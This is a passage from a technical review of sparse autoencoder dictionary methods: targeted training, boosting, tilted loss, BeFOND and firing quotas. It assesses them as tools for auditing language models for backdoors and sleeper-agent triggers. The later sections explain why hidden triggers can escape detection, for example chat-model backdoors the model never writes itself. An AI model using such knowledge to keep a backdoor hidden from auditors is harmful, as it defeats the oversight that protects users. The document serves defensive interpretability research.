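Researchers can also train a new dictionary entirely on the subject instead of adapting an existing one. All of its latents can then represent that subject and the ordinary features of language that occur alongside it. O'Neill and colleagues did this for medicine, using about 195,000 examples (some 50 million tokens) drawn mostly from medical exam questions. Their dictionaries covered one layer in each of two Gemma 2 models and had between 16,000 and 1 million latents.

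The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries with a similar number of active latents. Some of their latents represented specific conditions, such as infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents that the paper lists for comparison mostly represent common words, such as "often" and forms of "get". These are selected examples, so they don't show that Gemma Scope had no latent for mononucleosis.

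Neither set of dictionaries showed much shrinkage, so shrinkage can't explain why Gemma Scope's error on medical text was more linearly predictable than the other set's. Missing features are a more likely reason.

The comparison favours the medical dictionaries because the test used the same kind of text they were trained on. The largest also had one latent for every 47 training tokens, so some latents may have memorized particular exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues suggest training on 2 billion tokens of medical text as a next step.

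A dictionary trained on one subject can work on new sources within that subject. *Explanations that Transfer* trained a dictionary on one collection of medical documents and search queries, then tested it on five others, where its latents remained useful and interpretable. However, that dictionary represented whole documents rather than the tokens inside a language model, and its loss also rewarded matching queries to relevant documents. The result may therefore not carry over to the dictionaries an auditor would use.

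### A second dictionary for what the first one misses

Retraining a whole dictionary is wasteful if most of its latents are already good. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original dictionary unchanged and train a small second one on its reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e}$. The second dictionary reads the same activation $\mathbf{x}$ but tries to output the error:

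$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The combined reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}+\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents also targets the reconstruction error, but it uses ordinary text. On text about a single subject, much more of the error should come from concepts that the first dictionary lacks.

The researchers' original dictionary for a Qwen model was trained on English educational web pages. For each new subject, they trained a second dictionary of 1,024 latents on a billion tokens. They compared this with three alternatives: adding 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and training only those, fine-tuning the whole dictionary, and copying only the most changed latents from the fine-tuned version back into the original. The table gives the share of variance explained.

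| Method | Chemistry | General text after adapting to chemistry | Russian | General text after adapting to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.455 | 0.720 |
| Second dictionary | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| Extra latents | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| Copied latents | 0.590 | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.702 |

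Full fine-tuning gave the best results on the new subject but badly damaged the dictionary's performance on general text. The second dictionary achieved a large part of the improvement with almost no damage to that performance. Adding latents worked about as well but needed more active latents per token. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and again found gains in all three subjects they tried, though the gain for Russian was much smaller.

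In the Qwen experiments, the second dictionary helped most where the original dictionary performed worst. On Japanese, it raised the variance explained from 0.348 to 0.695. It seems a fairly small number of latents can fix a serious gap if the right training text is available.

Some of the new latents also had no close equivalent in the original dictionary. For one about hydrogen chemistry, the most similar original latent responded to personal relationships. Fine-tuning an existing dictionary doesn't guarantee such distinct latents, because training can improve reconstruction by turning every latent slightly towards the new subject. The latents would then still fire on the same passages, so an auditor reading those passages would see nothing new.

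However, the method needs a lot of text. Second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and this reduction fell below 1% only after about 200 million tokens. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 13.9 million tokens about physics, a popular subject. An auditor would probably find far less text about a dangerous, specialised subject.

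For an audit, the loss of general coverage is the easiest of these problems to solve. The auditor can use the original dictionary alongside the new one, which requires some extra storage and adds a second set of latents to read.

### Choosing the wrong subject, or learning the wrong pattern

All these methods require the auditor to choose a subject. That is reasonable for an obvious concern such as biological weapons, but harder for a hidden behaviour that could involve almost anything. Covering 1,000 subjects with Koriagin and colleagues' method would take only about a million latents, but it would need 200 billion tokens of text, or 200 million per subject. They combined only three second dictionaries at once. The variance explained on general text fell only from 0.719 to about 0.715 or slightly less, but a thousand dictionaries might interfere with one another much more.

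*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes tests that separate what an auditor can find before and after guessing the subject of a hidden quirk. Researchers applied public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to small Gemma models with such quirks. The main test used generic prompts unrelated to the quirk. A follow-up test used prompts designed to trigger it, for cases where an auditor has already worked out what kind of prompt does so. Results from targeted dictionaries belong with the follow-up test, because someone has already chosen the right text to train them on.

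Even when the training data covers the right subject, a dictionary can learn the form of the text instead of its content. Muhamed and colleagues found that training repeatedly on their seed of physics papers improved results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and answers. The dictionary had apparently fitted the layout of a paper. Training on text found by BM25 caused a similar problem, presumably because keyword search tends to return passages that share the seed's wording.

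Synthetic text carries a greater risk of this because a model writing thousands of passages from similar instructions tends to repeat itself. That may be why the extra biology text didn't help Anthropic's classifiers on prompts written by people.

Training on targeted text can also make a dictionary merge concepts that the model represents separately. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of training text in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. If nearly every nurse in the text is a woman, a dictionary can be sparser by using one latent for both concepts. Similarly, if all the text about weapons consists of requests to a chatbot and all the other text consists of articles, the dictionary could learn a latent for "request about weapons" that stays off when an article discusses weapons.

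A very narrow dataset may also cause more feature splitting, because the dictionary has latents left over once it has covered the few concepts in the text. A smaller dictionary would reduce this problem and take less time to inspect.

Most tests would not reveal such faults, because they measure how well a dictionary reconstructs text on the subject it was trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that separate evidence is needed to show that a dictionary recovers the model's features, that it is interpretable, and that it is useful for a task. The refusal experiment is unusually informative because the researchers knew which direction they wanted the dictionary to find.

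### Data from the suspect model

Training on targeted text fails when the feature depends on a trigger that the auditor doesn't know. An auditor can collect any amount of text about sabotage or data theft without including the phrase that switches the behaviour on. Antoun and colleagues could enrich the Gaperon mixture only because they knew the triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs text that is likely to contain it anyway.

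The best source is the suspect model's fine-tuning data. If someone planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, the trigger must appear there often enough for the model to have learned it. For example, if 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples contain the trigger, a dictionary trained on all 10,000 has the trigger in 1% of its training examples, the same share as in the enriched Gaperon mixture. The auditor would also find the resulting latent easier to understand, because the passages that activate it most strongly would include the trigger.

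But 100 examples are far fewer than the roughly 39,000 triggers in the enriched mixture, and repeating them would make the dictionary more likely to memorize them. Anthropic's sleeper-agent dictionaries isolated backdoor latents from data of this kind, but only by comparison with a clean model. A developer checking its own model for tampering would usually have the necessary data, but an outside auditor or a company that downloaded the model often wouldn't. The fine-tuning data also doesn't help if the backdoor entered during pretraining, as it did in Gaperon.

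An auditor who lacks the training data can train a dictionary on text the model generates. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) generated such text in *FaithfulSAE* by giving each model only the marker that begins a document and letting it continue freely. They trained dictionaries on 100 million or more tokens of the model's own output and compared them with dictionaries trained on web text.

One study, which did not look for backdoors, trained dictionaries on the model's own text out of concern that outside text may contain things the model never learned, which could lead a dictionary to learn latents that don't correspond to real features. The measure of this was the share of latents that fired on more than 10% of random token sequences. Dictionaries trained on the model's own text had a smaller share in five of seven models, and also did better when used to classify text. They were no more consistent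 across random seeds than dictionaries trained on web text, and in most models were slightly less so.

Whether text generated by the model would contain a trigger depends on how the backdoor got into the model. A model that learned its trigger during pretraining also learned to predict the trigger's words, so it should sometimes write them. In the standard Gaperon mixture, a trigger appears about once in 5 million tokens. If the model wrote triggers equally often, 100 million tokens of its output would contain about 20. That is very few, but an auditor could get more by generating more text, which wouldn't work with a web corpus that has no triggers.

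Backdoors planted in a chat model would be harder to catch this way. Developers often fine-tune a model only on its responses, so it learns to react to a trigger in the prompt without learning to write it, and its own output might never include the trigger. Records of real conversations would also lack the trigger until somebody had used it.

An auditor could instead target the behaviour. There are many possible triggers, but fewer things an attacker would plausibly want a model to do, such as leaking data or writing vulnerable code. Examples of these behaviours are fairly easy to collect or write. The trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries suggest this could work, since they had latents that could switch the model's language.

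A latent for the behaviour would not reveal the backdoor during an audit, because it would stay off until the trigger appeared. It might still be useful after the model's release if the developer ran the dictionary while people used the model, since the latent could fire when someone entered the trigger and the model began to misbehave. A linear probe trained on the same examples could also do this, and the comparisons between probes and dictionaries suggest that it would usually work at least as well.

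## Losses and learning rules that give rare features more weight

Even when the training text contains a feature, the ordinary loss and its gradient weight that feature in proportion to its frequency. Researchers have tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the tokens that a dictionary reconstructs worst, and a natural-gradient learning rule, which keeps the ordinary loss but takes larger steps for latents that rarely fire.

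### The tilted loss

*Decoding Dark Matter*, which also introduced the recipe for retrieving text on one subject, takes the tilted loss from general machine learning. For a batch of $N$ tokens with ordinary losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, it is

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the largest term dominates the sum, and the result approaches the largest loss in the batch. In between, the gradient is a weighted average over tokens, and token $i$ has the weight

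$$w_i=\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the high-loss token has 1% of the weight. At $t=1$ its weight is $e^5/(99e+e^5)$, or about 36%, and at $t=2$ it is about 97%.

Tilting the loss could change which features get latents. In the earlier example, the average loss favoured refining a common feature over representing a rare one by 100 to 1. But the missing rare feature adds $a^2$ to the loss on a token where it occurs, while the common feature's remaining error adds only $0.01a^2$. At a high tilt, the size of the loss on a token matters much more than how often it occurs, so the rare feature can get the latent.

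However, tilting has a limited effect because it weights each token only relative to others in the same batch. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, it can raise a token's weight from 1/4,096 to at most 1. A feature that occurs on one token in a million is still absent from almost every batch, and those batches train the dictionary on other features.

### Tests of tilting

Muhamed and colleagues first trained two tiny dictionaries from scratch on a 1-million-parameter model of children's stories. One used the ordinary loss and the other used a tilted loss with $t=10^9$, which in effect trains on the token with the highest loss in each batch. The tilted loss raised the average reconstruction error slightly but lowered the maximum, and it made errors on rare tokens smaller and less variable. Its latents also pointed in more varied directions. Explaining their variance took 40 principal components (independent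 directions of variation), compared with 21 for the ordinary loss.

These dictionaries had only 64 latents, 16 of which were active at a time, so they are a poor guide to large sparse ones. Some of the tilted latents, such as one for children's stories in general, were broader than the ordinary ones, and others were narrower. The paper interprets the narrower latents as specialists in rare concepts, but its example of a narrow latent fires on "an", a common word.

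In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma 2B dictionary on retrieved physics text, with tilts of 500 and $10^9$. As in their retrieval test, they looked at the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes. With tilting, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered, and a higher tilt increased the share further. The researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1, so the share could have grown because the tilted dictionaries covered more rare tokens or only because they covered fewer common ones.

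The researchers also repeated their perplexity test, which measures how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. Tilted dictionaries matched ordinary ones only at moderate sparsity, with about 85–100 active latents per token on physics text and 100–140 on toxic text. Outside those ranges, they reconstructed the activations less well. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training helped control the number of active latents.

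Tilted dictionaries scored higher on interpretability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from its ten strongest examples, then used it to predict which of ten passages would activate the latent. These predictions were more accurate for tilted dictionaries than for dictionaries fine-tuned on the same text with the ordinary loss. The ordinary-loss dictionaries did no better than the baseline trained on general web text. The paper attributes the improvement to the tilted latents being coarser. Coarse latents are easier to describe, but may be less useful to someone looking for a specific danger.

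Of the first ten latents in the dictionary trained with a tilt of 500, four were active on the physics test set, compared with seven of the first ten in the dictionary trained with the ordinary loss. According to the published explanations, the four responded to zeros, punctuation, commas and mathematical notation. None of these looks like a rare concept in physics, though ten latents are too few to judge a dictionary by.

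Muhamed and colleagues expect tilting the loss to make latents somewhat less precise for controlling the model. They don't test this by steering or ablation. Their successful experiment on removing gender from a job classifier used the ordinary loss.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that tilting makes latents more interpretable, because a shorter code can then describe which latents are active. Their example has 900 common data points and 100 rare ones. It assumes that tilting raises each latent's chance of firing from 10% to 12% on a common point and lowers it from 50% to 10% on a rare one. They calculate a saving of 25.2 bits per latent, but one of their entropies is wrong. With the correct value, the code is 53.1 bits shorter for the rare points and 54.3 bits longer for the common ones, so tilting makes it slightly longer overall. The argument weakens as features get rarer, because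 the code's total length weights each feature by its frequency, just as the ordinary loss does.

### What a high loss can mean

A token can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to rare features. Its text may be garbled, or its activation may be very large, which raises the loss because squared error grows with the square of the activation's length. On models like those of Delisle and Tan, where one direction accounts for almost all the variance, nearly every update under an extreme tilt could go to reducing small proportional errors along that direction.

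Tilting weights whole tokens, not individual features. Even if a missing rare feature causes a token's high loss, tilting also gives more weight to the dozens of common features in that token.

A rare feature can also be too weak to produce a high loss. Leaving it out then raises the loss by less than the normal variation between tokens, and some other token will have the highest loss in the batch. Tilting is therefore most likely to help with features that are both rare and strong.

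### Learning rare directions as fast as common ones

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, changes the learning rule. Suppose a latent's direction differs from its best value by an error $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, and its feature occurs with probability $p$. If no other features interfere, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the error as

$$\boldsymbol\varepsilon(s)=e^{-\eta ps}\,\boldsymbol\varepsilon(0)$$

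where $s$ is the training time. Natural-gradient descent divides the update by $p$, so the error shrinks as $e^{-\eta s}$ however rare the feature is. The idea is to measure a step by how much it changes the data that the dictionary predicts, instead of how far it moves the weights. Changing a direction that is seldom in use has little effect on the predictions, so the rule allows a larger step.

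The full theorem covers many latents at once. In BeFOND each latent is either on or off. Let $\mathbf E$ be a matrix that records how often each pair of latents is on together in a batch, with each latent's own frequency on the diagonal. Let $\mathbf E_p$ be the corresponding matrix for the reference probabilities that the update uses. If $\boldsymbol\Delta$ is the error in all the directions, then

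$$\text{ordinary: }\ \frac{d\boldsymbol\Delta}{ds}=-\eta\,\boldsymbol\Delta\,\mathbf E
\qquad
\text{natural: }\ \frac{d\boldsymbol\Delta}{ds}=-\eta\,\boldsymbol\Delta\,\mathbf E\,\mathbf E_p^{-1}$$

When $\mathbf E_p=\mathbf E$, the two matrices cancel and every direction improves at the same rate. The theorem also assumes that $\mathbf E$ is invertible, that the noise is equal in every dimension, and that the latent activations stay fixed during the update. A further result shows that if the two matrices differ by at most a fraction $\epsilon$, every direction still improves at no less than $1-\epsilon$ times the ideal rate.

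Vafaii and colleagues show that the Adam optimizer's rescaling only partly solves the problem. If one feature appears on one token in 100 and another on one in a million, their learning rates under ordinary gradient descent differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Under Adam, they differ by at least the square root of that factor, or 100. The calculation assumes known activations and fixes Adam's scaling at the value it should have once the directions are right, so it describes the end of training better than the beginning.

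The theorem describes only how fast the directions approach the best fit for the current batch. That batch may contain just one example of a rare feature, so learning the directions at equal rates doesn't make up for a lack of examples.

BeFOND speeds up learning but doesn't change which solution is best. If refining a common feature lowers the loss more than representing a rare one, that is still true under BeFOND. Tilting the loss can change which of the two lowers it more.

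BeFOND also drops the encoder and instead computes each token's latent activations through repeated updates, in which active latents suppress others that point in similar directions. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a latent based on a single weighted sum of the model's activation generally can't compute the exact probability that its feature is present, because other features overlap with it. This matters most for rare features, whose latents are especially prone to false activations.

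### Results on synthetic features

On SynthSAEBench, Vafaii and colleagues gave each dictionary 16,384 latents, one for every feature. The table shows the average F1 for the rarest quarter of features. The figures for the standard recipes are averages over three runs. Each figure for the improved recipes, which add measures such as resampling, comes from a single run.

| Design | Standard recipe | Improved recipe |
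|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.524 | – |
| Iterative activations, Adam | 0.726 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | – |

BeFOND is clearly the best, but much of the improvement is possible without natural gradients. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, scores 0.824, and better training more than doubles the Matryoshka score.

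The ablations give stronger evidence for the learning rule. The dictionary that used natural gradients for both the activations and the directions reached a rare-feature F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates. Two variants that learned the directions with ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000 updates, although one used natural gradients for the activations. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the learning rule was not the only difference.

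BeFOND's advantage over the standard Matryoshka design was much smaller when latents were scarce, as they are in dictionaries for language models. With 16,384 latents, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.90 for BeFOND and 0.58 for the standard design. With 4,096 latents for the same number of features, the averages were 0.81 and 0.76. This fits the argument that a learning rule can't make up for a shortage of latents.

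"Rare" is also relative, since even the rarest feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark would occur about 90,000 times in BeFOND's training data.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained dictionaries with 16,000 to 524,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They compared these dictionaries on two tests with Gemma Scope dictionaries, most of which had been trained on 8 billion tokens. One test measured how well a single latent could perform each of the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The other, RAVEL, measures whether researchers can change one attribute of something the model represents without changing the others.

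| Dictionary with 524,000 latents | Training tokens | Single-latent accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after training on about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma Scope used. As the number of latents grew from 16,000 to 524,000, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 and its RAVEL score from 0.786 to 0.827, while the accuracy of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries rose by only about 0.006.

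The thousandfold reduction in training tokens is less impressive than it sounds. BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries also roughly matched Gemma Scope's accuracy with 50 million tokens, so this test evidently doesn't require training on billions. At 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the best Gemma Scope dictionaries were slightly more accurate than BeFOND. The figure of 6 million also excludes the 500 million tokens the researchers used to compute statistics for rescaling the activations beforehand.

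More importantly, these tests provide little evidence about rare features. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens has only a 45% chance of appearing in 6 million. The tasks mostly involve familiar subjects, so BeFOND could do well on them without learning any unusual concepts.

Finding rarer concepts would take more text, and BeFOND trains slowly. With 524,000 latents, it took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens using eight Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At those speeds, 100 million tokens, enough for about 100 examples of a one-in-a-million feature, would take BeFOND about 27 hours and BatchTopK about 2.

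### Firing quotas

A different approach controls how often each latent fires. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Kola Ayonrinde found that the firing frequencies of latents in public GPT-2 dictionaries closely followed a power law, except that the rarest latents fired less often than the law predicts. Ayonrinde argues that these latents are dying because they receive so few updates.

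One remedy extends the auxiliary loss for dead latents to dying ones. It applies to latents in the least active quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the power law predicts. The other, called Feature Choice, replaces the usual limit on active latents per token with a quota of tokens for each latent. The latent ranked $i$ by frequency fires on the $m_i$ tokens in the batch that match it best, where

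$$m_i\propto\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2, Ayonrinde estimated $\alpha$ at about 1 and $\beta$ at about 6.8. Since every latent fires in every batch, none can die.

The same guarantee makes the method unsuitable for very rare features. The experiments used batches of 1,536 tokens, so each latent had to fire on at least one token in 1,536. A latent for a one-in-a-million feature would have to fire about 650 times per occurrence of the feature, and the extra firings would train it on tokens without the feature. The shortfall among the rarest latents may also be partly real, if the features themselves are rarer than a power law predicts.

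The improved BatchTopK recipe that Vafaii and colleagues tested uses a milder version. For the first 90% of training, each latent keeps its strongest positive activation in every batch. After that, a latent can stay off until its feature appears. The recipe nearly doubled BatchTopK's F1 on rare features, though it also included other changes.

Researchers could also weight each feature directly by $1/p$, which would cancel the effect of its frequency on the loss. But they would first need to know $p$ and which tokens contain the feature. The firing pattern of an existing latent can provide an estimate, so this weighting could improve a poor latent for a rare feature, but it would not help find a feature that no latent responds to.

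### Whether this would help find a backdoor

None of these three papers tests its method on a model with a backdoor, although Muhamed and colleagues say they are particularly interested in trying theirs on AI safety problems. The methods cannot help if the dictionary's training text contains no triggers.

These methods have a better chance of working when triggers are present but rare. In the standard Gaperon mixture, about one in every 1,200 batches of 4,096 tokens would contain a trigger. Within those batches, a tilted loss could increase the trigger's weight by far more than the fiftyfold enrichment that improved detection in Gaperon, but only if the dictionary reconstructs the trigger's token worse than almost every other token in the batch. The dictionary would also learn from far fewer examples than the enriched mixture supplied.
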